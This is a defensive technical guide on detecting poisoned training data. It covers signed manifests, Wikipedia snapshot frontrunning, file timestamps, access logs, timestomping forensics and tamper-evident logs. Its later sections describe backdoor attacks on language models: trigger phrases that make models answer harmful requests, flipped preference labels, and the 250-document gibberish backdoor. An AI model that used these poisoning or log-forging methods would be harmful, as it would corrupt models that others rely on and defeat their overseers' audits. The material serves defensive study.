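It recommends that an organisation keep the data it already holds in an append-only database, where nobody can overwrite an earlier entry. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision, and anyone who crops or resizes an image should add the result as a new entry with a note of the change. The organisation should check the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, it should abort the run and audit the whole database.

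The sheet gives advice and contains no experiments of its own. Its estimates of the cost of web-scale poisoning and how much data it can reach come from the study by Carlini and colleagues. One of its rules of thumb is questionable. The NSA suggests that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones an attack, but the attack on the network-traffic detector by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues worked better when it was gradual.

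### Poison that was there before the snapshot

If the data were already poisoned when the owner made the snapshot, all the hashes match and the comparison doesn't detect the poison. An attacker can exploit this by timing an edit to get into a snapshot. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of all its articles, and many text datasets use these copies. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before the copying stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

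"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. The program that makes the snapshot copies articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour. They then compared these predictions with the time editors take to undo bad edits. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that limits on editing would keep a real attacker below 6.5%. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison.

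Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from malicious edits made at random times, because vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect. Another option is to hold each copy for a day and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. About 90% of bad edits are undone within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Neither measure helps against a subtle edit that editors accept.

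### A manifest that the attacker can rewrite

An intruder who can edit both the data and an unsigned manifest can flip a label and then update the manifest to match. A signature prevents this only if the intruder can't use the signing key, so the key should not be on the server that stores the data. An insider with legitimate access to the key can still sign a false manifest. Keeping a copy of the original root hash with another department or company makes the false manifest detectable.

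A valid signature also doesn't show that a manifest is the latest one. Suppose the owner corrected 500 labels last month. An attacker who restores the previous version of the data and its manifest brings back the 500 errors, and every hash and signature is still valid. The owner therefore has to record the current version number somewhere the attacker can't change it.

A compromised publisher could also give different users different lists. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording links, captions and hashes in public logs, like those already used for website certificates. Users could then check that they all received the same list.

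### Harmless changes on a large scale

Converting a whole collection to a new image format changes every file hash, so comparing hashes can no longer single out a poisoned image. Hashing the decoded pixels solves this for lossless formats such as PNG, but JPEG compression changes the pixels slightly. The owner can instead keep the original files, repeat the conversion with the same software and settings, and compare the results. If the program always produces the same output from the same input, the conversion didn't cause any remaining difference. Reordering is easier to handle because sorting both manifests by identifier removes its effect.

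Large deletions can hide smaller ones. In 2024, LAION published a new version of LAION-5B without 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION also used a safety filter to remove about 65 million other samples, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which missing links were the suspected ones. An attacker's deletions would be just as hard to find in such a revision.

Large corrections cause the same difficulty. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation labels were wrong, so correcting them all would change about 6,000 labels. If an attacker added 150 flips, a random sample of 100 changes would include at least one of them 92% of the time. But careful annotators disagree about many ImageNet labels, so one doubtful change among 100 would not be suspicious.

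### Data without an earlier version

New samples have no earlier version in the snapshot to compare them with. Hashing them on arrival protects them only from later changes, and the NSA notes that data collected by crawling the web have no original curated version to hash. It suggests trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. It advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data carefully not to use them for now.

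Much of a dataset may have no useful earlier version to compare with. If a dataset grows by 10% a month, only 32% of its samples are at least a year old, so a snapshot from a year ago can't reveal changes to the other 68%.

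## Checking file timestamps against access logs

Hashes show that a file has changed since the snapshot, but not who changed it or when. An owner can often learn both from file timestamps and access logs. They also help when no snapshot exists, since an unexplained write to the label file at midnight is worth investigating.

The check compares two separate records of a file edit. The filesystem updates the file's timestamps, and if logging is on, the operating system or storage service adds a line to a log. Someone who falsifies only one of these records leaves a contradiction.

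### Timestamps on Linux

Linux keeps up to four timestamps for each file. The table summarises their descriptions in the Linux Programmer's Manual's *INODE(7)*.

| Timestamp | Event it records | Operations that update it |
|---|---|---|
| atime | Last access | Reading the content, running the file |
| mtime | Last modification of the content | Writing, shortening the file |
| ctime | Last change of content or status | Writing, changing the owner, permissions or number of links |
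| btime | Creation ("birth") | None after creation |

The c in ctime stands for "change", though people often take ctime for the creation time. Renaming a file updates its ctime but not its atime or mtime, according to GNU's *File timestamps*. Most Linux filesystems did not support btime, the creation time, when the 2017 edition of the manual came out, but common ones such as ext4 now do.

Programs can set a file's atime and mtime to any value, and archive tools routinely do this to give unpacked files their original dates. Linux has no equivalent function for ctime, and setting the mtime by hand updates the ctime to the current system time. A ctime later than the mtime therefore means that the file or its metadata changed after the last apparent edit, though the change may only have been a rename. An intruder with full control of the machine can falsify ctime too.

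The access time is the least useful of the four because many systems rarely or never update it, in order to run faster. By default, Linux skips most updates within 24 hours of the last one unless the file has changed since. *Signature Based Detection of User Events for Post-Mortem Forensic Analysis* (2013) notes that Windows Vista and Windows 7 by default did not update the access time when somebody opened a file.

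A folder has its own modification time (mtime), which changes when someone creates or deletes a file in it. If an attacker deletes two of the twelve photographs in a folder, the remaining ten keep their timestamps but the folder gets a new mtime.

Each timestamp holds only the latest event. If an intruder edits a file on Monday and the regular pipeline rewrites it on Tuesday, the mtime shows only Tuesday's write, while an access log keeps a record of both.

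### The two sets of timestamps in NTFS

NTFS, the standard Windows filesystem, stores two sets of timestamps for each file, one in the \$STANDARD_INFORMATION attribute and the other in \$FILE_NAME. Each set records when the file was created, modified and accessed, and when its metadata changed. Y-Security's *T1070.006 Timestomp* explains that Windows shows users the \$STANDARD_INFORMATION timestamps and that ordinary programs can change them. The Windows kernel manages the \$FILE_NAME timestamps, which are harder to alter.

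NTFS, the usual Windows file system, keeps two sets of timestamps for each file, in attributes called $STANDARD_INFORMATION and $FILE_NAME. Windows normally updates the second set only when somebody creates, renames or moves the file. If an image's creation date is 2 March in the first set and 9 September in the second, someone may have backdated the image, or they may have unpacked it in September from an archive that preserved its March date.

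### Object storage and Git

Large datasets are often kept in object storage, such as Amazon's S3, where changing any part of a file means replacing the whole file. The service sets the last-modified time from its own clock, and the uploader can't choose it. For a large file uploaded in parts, this time is when the upload began, so it can be hours earlier than the log entry for the finished upload.

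If the owner has turned on versioning, every upload gets a new version identifier and the older versions remain available. The owner can then download the versions from before and after a suspicious upload and compare their labels. Without versioning, an upload overwrites the previous content.

Git records two dates for each saved version, or commit. The author date is when somebody originally made the change, and the commit date is when somebody last applied it to the project's history. Rearranging the history normally changes the commit date but not the author date, so the two often differ.

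Both dates on a commit come from the computer of the person making it, who can set them freely, so they are weak evidence on their own. The hosting service's record of when each commit arrived is stronger because it uses a different clock. If a commit dated 1 March arrives on 9 September, someone may have backdated it or left the work on a laptop for six months.

Git does not store mtimes. Someone who downloads a repository gets files dated today, whatever the age of their contents.

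### What an access log contains

A useful log entry records the time, the account, the program or network address, the operation, the file, whether the operation succeeded, and a sequence number or other identifier. The Linux audit system also records the account a person originally logged in with. If an annotator logs in and then switches to the administrator account, the entry can show both accounts.

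Much of the access data needed for this check is missing unless somebody has turned on logging. Linux does not record who opened a file until an administrator adds a rule for that file or its folder. Windows requires both a general audit policy and a setting on the files themselves. Amazon's CloudTrail records changes to a storage bucket's settings by default, but the owner has to turn on logging of individual uploads, downloads and deletions. S3's separate access logs are also off by default, and Amazon does not guarantee that they are complete.

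File rules in the Linux audit system usually record when a program opens a file for writing, but not each write that follows. A program that opens the label file at 09:00 and keeps it open can therefore change it at 11:30 without a new log entry. To explain an mtime, the owner has to find when a program last opened the file and how long that program ran.

### Allowing for clock error

Before comparing two times, the owner needs to know how accurate both clocks are. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, review how security systems reason about time. They describe the error of each clock by a bound δ, which includes the rounding of its timestamps. An event with timestamp t then took place between t − δ and t + δ. Event A certainly came before event B only if

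$$t_B-t_A>\delta_A+\delta_B$$

Suppose the file server's clock is accurate to within two seconds and the log server's to within one. A file has an mtime of 14:05:09, and the log shows a quick write at 14:05:07. The true time is between 14:05:07 and 14:05:11 for the mtime and between 14:05:06 and 14:05:08 for the log entry. These intervals overlap, so the two records may well describe the same write. If the log entry were from 14:04:30, the difference would be 39 seconds, far more than the three seconds that clock error could explain, and the owner would need another explanation.

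Clock errors can be large. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% had clocks within ten seconds of a reference clock. A dataset owner can measure the error using writes they trust. If the mtimes of 200 short pipeline writes are all between 38 and 42 seconds later than the matching log entries, the clock that sets the mtimes is about 40 seconds ahead of the log's clock. Subtracting 40 seconds from the mtimes leaves an error of about two seconds. A difference of a whole number of hours usually comes from time zones or daylight saving time.

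When a clock is completely wrong, other evidence can still limit the possible dates. *Forensic Analysis of the HackRF One with PortaPack Mayhem Firmware* (2026) examines a portable radio device that moved its date forward by one day every time it started. Some of its recordings occupied memory card space left by a deleted file, which had been copied there on 23 August 2024. The next block held a file that a computer had written on 17 September. The device must therefore have made the recordings between those two dates, whatever their timestamps showed.

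Two snapshots can also narrow down when a file changed. If an image still has its original hash in the March manifest but a different one in the April manifest, it changed between the two, even if its timestamp shows January.

### Contradictions to look for

An owner can compare hashes, timestamps and logs using a few rules that should hold for ordinary edits. Heinzl and Nissl warn that a mismatch counts as evidence of manipulation only after the investigator has ruled out clock error, harmless operations that preserve timestamps, and confusion between files. For example, a log line about "labels.csv" may refer to a file of that name in another folder.

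If a file's content has changed but its modification time (mtime) has not, this suggests that somebody edited the file and then restored its old mtime. The owner needs a hash and an mtime from an earlier date to detect this. A synchronisation program or an editing tool set to preserve dates has the same effect. A failing disk can also change a few bits of a file without updating any timestamp, including the ctime, but restoring an mtime gives the file a new ctime.

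If a file's modification time has no matching write in the access log, somebody may have deleted the log entry or changed the file in a way the log did not cover, such as by attaching the disk to another computer. More often, logging was off at the time or the log no longer goes back that far. The file may also have come from another machine with its modification time intact, in which case the matching write is in that machine's log.

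A metadata-change time (ctime) later than any logged operation can mean that someone altered the file's timestamps or permissions without leaving a log entry. But many logs cover only writes, so an ordinary rename produces the same mismatch. Some backup programs also update the ctime of unchanged files by creating extra links to them, which changes the link count.

A write is suspicious if it came from an unexpected account or took place outside a pipeline run. To check, the owner needs a list of the accounts allowed to write to the dataset and the start and end times of every run. A write that matches neither suggests a stolen password or an insider, but an engineer may have repaired a broken file by hand, or a failed run may have restarted hours later. An attacker who controls the pipeline's own account can pass this check by writing during a normal run.

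If sequence numbers are missing from the log, an intruder may have deleted the entries, but logging systems also lose records when overloaded, and a restart can reset the counter. Heinzl and Nissl add that attackers can exploit timing faults in a logging system to make it lose particular records.

A gap's timing may help explain it. Suppose a log normally has ten gaps in a 30-day month, at random times. The chance that any of them lies within ten seconds of a given edit is 10 × 20/2,592,000, or about one in 13,000. However, gaps caused by overload are most likely when the server is busy, for instance while the pipeline rewrites a large file, so a gap next to such a write is much less suspicious.

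### Copies, backups and container builds

Ordinary maintenance breaks some of these rules for thousands of files at once. The table shows the usual effects on Linux, though program settings can change them.

| Operation | Content | mtime | ctime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | Changed | New | New |
| Edit followed by restoring the mtime | Changed | Old | New |
| Renaming or changing permissions | Same | Old | New |
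| Copy that preserves dates | Same | Old | New |
| Copy that does not preserve dates | Same | New | New |
| Restoring an older version from a backup | Older version | Older date | New |
| Disk corruption | Changed | Old | Old |

Synchronising a file preserves its mtime, like copying with dates preserved, but the mtime comes from the other computer's clock. The file's mtime may therefore be later than the current time on the receiving computer.

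Container builds are a common cause of identical timestamps. A container image packages a program with the files it needs, sometimes including data. Some build systems give every file the same fixed date so that repeating the build produces an image with the same hash. Two builds can then contain different label files with the same mtime. *Trouble With Time* (2026) describes a related practice: builders replace the compile time stored inside a program with a special marker, so an old or impossible date in such a file is not a sign of tampering.

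A large restore gives every file a new ctime within a short period. If an owner restores 50,000 images between 03:00 and 03:20, an image with a ctime of 17:45 stands out. But if an attacker alters five images during the restore, those images would be very hard to find from timestamps alone. It is therefore best to compare hashes first and examine timestamps and logs only for files whose content has changed.

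### A worked example

A company filters email with a model that it retrains every month. The labels are in one file, labels.csv, which an automated pipeline updates each night between 02:00 and 02:20. On 1 September at 09:00, the owner saved a signed manifest with the file's hash and all its labels. On 14 September, before training, the owner finds the following:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Hash in the manifest of 1 September | 7c1e… |
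| Hash on 14 September | b209… |
| mtime | 1 September, 02:11:40 |
| ctime | 9 September, 23:47:52 |

The pipeline has not changed the file since the manifest because no new labels arrived. The owner finds these six entries in the log, where a gap in the numbers of the last four would mean missing records:

| Number | Time | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,118 | 1 September, 02:11:38 | pipeline | Opened labels.csv for writing |
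| 40,672 | 1 September, 09:00:04 | snapshot | Opened labels.csv for reading |
| 57,301 | 9 September, 23:44:15 | reviewer3 | Logged in |
| 57,302 | 9 September, 23:46:58 | reviewer3 | Opened labels.csv for writing |
| 57,305 | 9 September, 23:47:51 | reviewer3 | Changed the timestamps of labels.csv |
| 57,306 | 9 September, 23:49:30 | reviewer3 | Logged out |

The file server's clock is accurate to two seconds and the log's to one. The owner reasons as follows:

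1. The hashes differ, so the content changed after the manifest. The mtime is from before the manifest, so it can't be the time of the latest edit.
2. Disk corruption would explain a changed hash with an old mtime, but it would not have produced the new ctime.
3. The ctime is one second later than entry 57,305. That is within the three seconds that the clocks allow, so both probably record the same event, in which someone changed the file's timestamps.
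4. A write after that event would have given the file a new mtime. The last edit therefore took place between 23:46:57 and 23:47:52, allowing for the log's clock error.
5. The account belongs to a person who reviews labels. There was no pipeline run at the time and no approved request for a correction.
6. Restoring a backup would also give the file an old mtime. But the new hash matches none of the stored versions, so this was not an unmodified backup.
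7. Numbers 57,303 and 57,304 are missing. The logging service counted two records lost through overload that evening, which explains the gap. An intruder who deleted entries would also have had more reason to delete the ones about labels.csv.

The owner then compares the labels with those in the manifest. Of 212 changed labels, 208 went from "spam" to "legitimate" and four went the other way. Bowker's test gives a statistic of 196 with one degree of freedom, so the changes are far more one-sided than would be expected if corrections were equally likely in both directions.

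The evidence strongly suggests that someone using the account reviewer3 changed 212 labels and then restored the old modification time. It does not establish that the reviewer did it, because someone else may have had the password. The reviewer may also have innocently corrected a batch of wrongly reported emails, without asking for approval, using a tool that preserves dates. The owner should restore the old labels, check where the login came from, speak to the reviewer, and have someone else label a sample of the 212 emails.

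The owner needed the hash to know that the labels had changed and the log to know which account to investigate. Without the hash, the write and the timestamp change could have come from someone replacing the file with an identical copy.

### Forged timestamps

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists falsifying file times as "Timestomp". According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, attackers often copy the times of other files in the same folder so that a new or altered file does not attract attention.

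*Trouble With Time* lists four hacking groups that have used the technique to hide when a breach happened. It also describes two malicious programs that falsified dates. POSHSPY gave downloaded programs dates before 2013 to exploit detection tools that treat old files as safer. UPSTYLE restored files' original timestamps after it finished, much like the edit to labels.csv. These intrusions did not target training data, but the same traces would be useful to a dataset owner.

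On NTFS, an investigator can start by comparing the two sets of timestamps. Windows also keeps other records of file activity. Palmbach and Breitinger (2020), in *Artifacts for Detecting Timestamp Manipulation in NTFS on Windows and Their Reliability*, note that earlier research had concentrated on the table of files and on a log that NTFS uses to recover from crashes. They show how to use four more sources:

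- The change journal lists recent changes to files, including changes to their timestamps.
- Link files are shortcuts, many of which Windows creates when a user opens a file.
- Prefetch files help Windows start programs faster and show when it ran them.
- Event logs record logins and other system activity.

If an attacker falsifies a file's timestamp without altering the change journal, the journal will contain an entry that contradicts the timestamp. *Forensic Detection of Timestamp Manipulation for Digital Forensic Investigation* compared existing detection methods and found those based on NTFS journals the most effective. Earlier journal-based methods sometimes flagged normal events as manipulation or worked only in limited cases, so the paper proposes a new algorithm. The change journal has a maximum size, and Windows discards the oldest entries when it is full, so investigators should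 copy it as soon as they suspect tampering.

Forgery tools can leave recognisable patterns in timestamps. In *Time for Truth*, Galhuber and Luh tested seven such tools and a script of their own, and identified traces that point to falsified data. They also compiled rules for how every permissible file operation in NTFS affects timestamps. Some ordinary applications break these rules, so a timestamp that breaks one may only show which application wrote the file. In *timestamp patterns in windows forensics*, the same researchers report that these patterns can be distinctive enough to identify the application.

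The patterns also depend on whether Windows or Linux tools made the change. Windows users have been able to run Linux commands on NTFS files since 2016. In *Analyzing Windows Subsystem for Linux Metadata to Detect Timestamp Forgery*, Singh and Gupta recommend that investigators consider the patterns of both sets of tools. This matters for datasets because many people prepare their data with Linux tools on a Windows computer.

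Automatic detection rules need exceptions for harmless programs, because otherwise each software update or large copy could cause many false alarms. Elastic's *Potential Timestomp in Executable Files*, a published rule for detecting falsified times on program files, ignores changes made by the Windows installer, the disk clean-up program and Robocopy, a tool for copying files. An earlier version also ignored the file-synchronisation program OneDrive. However, the rule will also miss a falsified date if the change came through one of the programs it ignores.

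Falsifying every trace consistently is difficult. *Understanding strategies and challenges of timestamp tampering* reports a study in which advanced university students tried to alter timestamps on a running computer. Their success depended on how much they knew about the different traces and on technical limits to changing them. A skilled attacker may still succeed, and Heinzl and Nissl point out that a forged sequence of times can be entirely consistent, so passing all these checks does not prove the timestamps are genuine.

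### Making logs hard to rewrite

One objection to this method is that an intruder who can edit the dataset may also be able to edit the log. Security researchers often avoid this problem. Heinzl and Nissl examined 38 papers on detecting intrusions from records of system activity, and 28 of them either assumed the records were trustworthy or excluded tampering with them. None of the 38 explained which of its conclusions would still hold if an attacker had deleted, delayed or forged some records.

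Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a partial solution in 1998. They linked the entries of a log with hashes and protected each one with a secret key that the machine uses once and then destroys. In simplified form, if $D_j$ is entry j, H is a hash function and $A_j$ is the current key, the machine computes

$$Y_j=H(Y_{j-1}\,\|\,D_j),\qquad Z_j=\mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j),\qquad A_{j+1}=H(A_j)$$

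The value $Y_j$ depends on all the entries so far, because each step includes the previous result. The tag $Z_j$ is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. After writing $Z_j$, the machine calculates the next key and erases the old one. A separate trusted machine keeps the first key, from which it can recompute all the others and check every tag.

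Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after entry 1,000 and finds the key for entry 1,001. They want to delete entry 900, which shows how they got in. Deleting it would change $Y$ for every later entry, so they would need new tags for entries 901 to 1,000. The keys for those tags no longer exist on the machine, and working backwards from the current key would mean reversing the hash function. The trusted machine would therefore detect the deletion.

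The intruder can still write false entries from 1,001 onwards, because they have the key for these. They may also cut off the end of the log, since the remaining entries and tags stay valid. To detect this, the trusted machine has to know roughly how many entries there should be. For example, the logging machine could report its latest entry number every minute.

Checking one entry in a simple chain can require reading a large part of the log. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach replaced the chain with a Merkle tree. The keeper of the log regularly publishes the tree's root, and auditors can then ask for short proofs that a particular entry is still in the log and that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. For a log of 80 million events, they estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that it contains one randomly chosen event, while their proof took three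 kilobytes.

This works only if the auditors compare the roots they receive. Otherwise, a dishonest keeper could show a different log to each of them.

A simpler precaution is to send every log entry immediately to another machine that only accepts additions and has different administrators. An intruder on the file server can't delete entries already sent but can stop the server from sending new ones, so the second machine should raise an alarm when entries stop arriving.

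Some storage services also offer write-once retention, which prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a file for a set period. In the strictest mode of S3's Object Lock, even the account owner can't shorten that period. Someone with write access can still upload a newer version under the same name, so the investigator has to read the protected version, not just the latest one.

The owner has to keep access logs until somebody reviews them. If an attacker alters labels in January and the owner checks them before training in June, a log with a 90-day retention period may no longer contain the relevant entries. The owner can avoid this by keeping the logs for as long as the data.

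All these methods protect entries after the logging system has recorded them. An intruder who controls the system that creates the entries can record false ones with valid hashes and signatures. Heinzl and Nissl conclude that if an attacker controls all the sensors, records alone cannot establish that an unobserved event took place.

### Poison that arrives through authorised writes

Even a complete and genuine log can't reveal poison that arrived in an ordinary way, such as through the regular scraper. When a dishonest annotator enters a false label, the log shows a permitted account entering a label during working hours. Spam written to corrupt a filter's training data would appear in the mail server's log as ordinary incoming mail.

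When data comes from a supplier, the customer's log begins with the delivery, so it contains no record of earlier changes, including any poisoning. The supplier's own logs and signed manifests could extend the record further back, but the customer would have to trust the supplier to have kept them honestly.

A log is still useful after another method has found this kind of poison. If a label audit finds 50 false labels, the owner may find from the log that 45 came from one account. The owner can then list everything else that account wrote, including correctly labelled samples that the audit would not have flagged, and apply the tests in "Tracking label shares over time and by contributor".

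## Preference labels and unlabelled text in language-model training

Most of the data used to train language models has no class labels like "cat" or "dog", but it has other kinds of labels. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Curators usually tag each document with its source, its language and a quality score. In fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests and answers, which may have tags for the task and for whether the request is safe. In preference learning, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

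The tests on class counts work unchanged on source, language and task tags. If a program assigned the tags, the owner can also rerun it. If a tag differs the second time, somebody changed the tag or the text, or the program is now a different version.

Safety tags allow a stricter check, because a request tagged "harmful" should come with a refusal. In one experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers fine-tuned an open model to answer harmful requests followed by three Latin words and to refuse other harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests in their data included these words and had harmful answers. A classifier that recognises refusals would reveal these missing refusals even to an owner who didn't know the trigger. The attacker could tag the poisoned requests "safe" to avoid this check, but a label audit might find the wrong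 tags.

### Why counts of chosen answers reveal nothing

Developers use preference pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually train a reward model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. In both cases, a label flip swaps the chosen and rejected answers.

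Annotators normally see the two answers as A and B in random order, so each is the better one about half the time. If an attacker flips 3,000 of 10,000 labels, choosing the pairs by their content, about half of the flips go each way and the totals for A and B barely change. The totals would only reveal a preference for one position, such as an annotator who always clicks on A. Many datasets store the answers in fields named "chosen" and "rejected". Every pair then has one of each, so flipping labels can't change the totals.

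### Agreement and win rates

Agreement between annotators does respond to flips. If two honest annotators agree on a share a of pairs, and one of them starts flipping a random share f of their labels, the agreement becomes

$$a' = a(1-f)+(1-a)f = a-f(2a-1)$$

If two annotators normally agree on 75% of pairs and 10% of one annotator's labels are flipped at random, agreement falls to 70%. On 1,000 pairs that both have labelled, this is 50 fewer agreements, or 3.7 standard deviations. On harder pairs, where they normally agree 60% of the time, the same flip rate removes only 20 agreements, or 1.3 standard deviations. Once a drop is detected, the method of Dawid and Skene can estimate which annotator is responsible.

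An attacker usually wants to promote something in particular. The dataset's owner can check for this by taking all pairs in which exactly one answer has some feature, such as a brand name, and counting how often that answer is chosen. Suppose 400 of 50,000 pairs qualify and the answer naming the brand is normally chosen in half of them. The expected count is 200, with a standard deviation of 10. If the attacker flips 60 labels in the brand's favour, the count rises to 260, six standard deviations above normal, although only 0.12% of all labels have changed.

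The owner doesn't know which feature to test and may have to try thousands. With 10,000 features, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.000005. To reach that threshold, a feature that normally wins half the time must occur in at least 19 pairs, because even 18 wins out of 18 would have a p-value of 0.000008. A backdoor's trigger is in the prompt, so the owner needs to group the pairs by prompt instead. For example, the owner can take all prompts that contain a given phrase and count how often a refusal wins.

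Length is an obvious feature to include. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, a 2024 attack in which a dishonest annotator flips labels so that the model writes longer answers. In one version, the model does this only after a trigger word. If the longer answer normally wins 55% of 10,000 pairs, flipping 300 labels to favour the longer answer would raise its wins by six standard deviations. New instructions telling annotators to value detail could have the same effect, so the owner should check whether the change coincided with any such instructions.

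### Disagreement with an independent reward model

A reward model trained on other data can act as an extra annotator. Reward models commonly assume that an answer with score $r_1$ beats one with score $r_2$ with probability

$$P(1\text{ beats }2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If the rejected answer scores three points higher than the chosen one, the model gives the recorded label a probability of only 4.7%. Even so, if 1% of labels are flips, Bayes' rule gives this pair only a 17% probability of being one, because flips are rare and disagreement is common. There is an 83% probability that an annotator honestly preferred the lower-scoring answer.

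Counting how often the reward model disagrees with the labels across the whole dataset helps detect flipped labels only if there are many of them. Suppose the model normally disagrees with a quarter of the labels. Randomly flipping 1% of 50,000 pairs raises the number of disagreements by an average of 250, or 2.6 standard deviations. Flipping 0.3% raises it by an average of 75, which is well within chance variation.

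Attacks have succeeded with less than 1% of the preference data poisoned. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on examining reward models, cites work that planted a harmful backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, and work that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an early attack on preference data, in which poisoning a reward model's training data planted a backdoor. A trigger phrase then made the language model comply with harmful requests.

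*PoisonBench* (2024) is a benchmark for measuring such attacks. According to the paper on dialect bias, *PoisonBench* found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned preference data and the effect of the attack. Log-linear usually means that raising the share from 0.1% to 1% adds about as much effect as raising it from 1% to 10%. *PoisonBench* also notes that owners usually lack full records of how their preference data was produced, because they rely on outside annotators or on another company's model. Without those records, the tests for each contributor are impossible.

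Some attacks need more poisoned data than backdoors do. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only inject new pairs needs a number that grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The injected pairs have to outweigh genuine pairs about the same kinds of prompt. A backdoor can use a trigger that no genuine pair contains, which may explain why it needs so little poisoned data.

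Newer methods learn to recognise flipped preference labels during training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) fits a model that uses features such as answer length to estimate how likely each pair is to be flipped. The estimates clearly separated flipped pairs from the others. However, the paper treats flips as noise that follows a pattern, and an attacker's flips need not follow it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier robust training methods for stored preference data address random noise and changes in the data's distribution. The defences it lists against deliberate attacks are all for systems that collect feedback while they train.

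### Two hundred and fifty documents

Attackers have far more opportunity to poison pretraining text. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university partners published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text.

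The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They repeated each of these setups three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

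The backdoor made the models write gibberish after the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

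With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed in all of them. A second experiment taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on, not on their share of the data. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned for the same behaviour, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned samples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 samples or 100,000.

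The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, but it is a simple and mostly harmless behaviour. Anthropic says on its website that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They did test a simplified version of that fine-tuning on the language-switching backdoor, using up to 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. This reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero in the pretrained model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples reduced it to below 30%.

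A later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), suggests that more complex backdoors need much more poisoned data. It tested backdoors for models that act as agents, using a 4-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of text. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts after all later training. With 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01%), the figure was 0.8%, and with 2,500 it was 1.4%. The difference between these last two results means little because there was only one training run at each rate. In both, the backdoor nearly failed, even with at least ten times as many poisoned documents as were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

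### Why proportions can't reveal them

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion, so its poison rate was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The poisoning rate for the smallest model was 0.0035%. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest corpus holds 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. Detecting so small a share with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would require about four trillion documents in each sample, roughly 15,000 times as many as the corpus contains.

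Removing a fixed share of suspicious documents is no better. Discarding the most suspicious 1% would remove 2.6 million documents to catch 250, and might miss them. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for poisons that look clean, therefore sets the share to remove separately for each corpus. It looks for properties that an attack depends on, which are hard to hide.

Counting smaller units is more promising. If all 250 documents come from one website that normally supplies 20, the site's count rises by 56 standard deviations. The owner can also count phrases. If an earlier corpus suggests that a phrase should occur once, 14 occurrences would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for a billion phrases, and the trigger occurs 250 times. But product names, news events and website templates also produce huge numbers of new phrases. The owner therefore needs a further criterion, such as whether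 the text after the phrase is unusually hard to predict, which would detect gibberish but not fluent false statements.

### Duplicates, sources and earlier copies

Duplicate detection finds poison that an attacker has posted in many copies. A common method breaks each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity is

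$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two pages that each contain 1,000 sequences and share 900 of them have a similarity, J, of 900/1,100, or 0.82. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so MinHash applies many hash functions to each document's set of sequences and keeps only the smallest value from each function. For each function, the probability that two documents have the same smallest value equals J, so the share of matching values estimates their similarity, and documents with many matching values are easy to look up.

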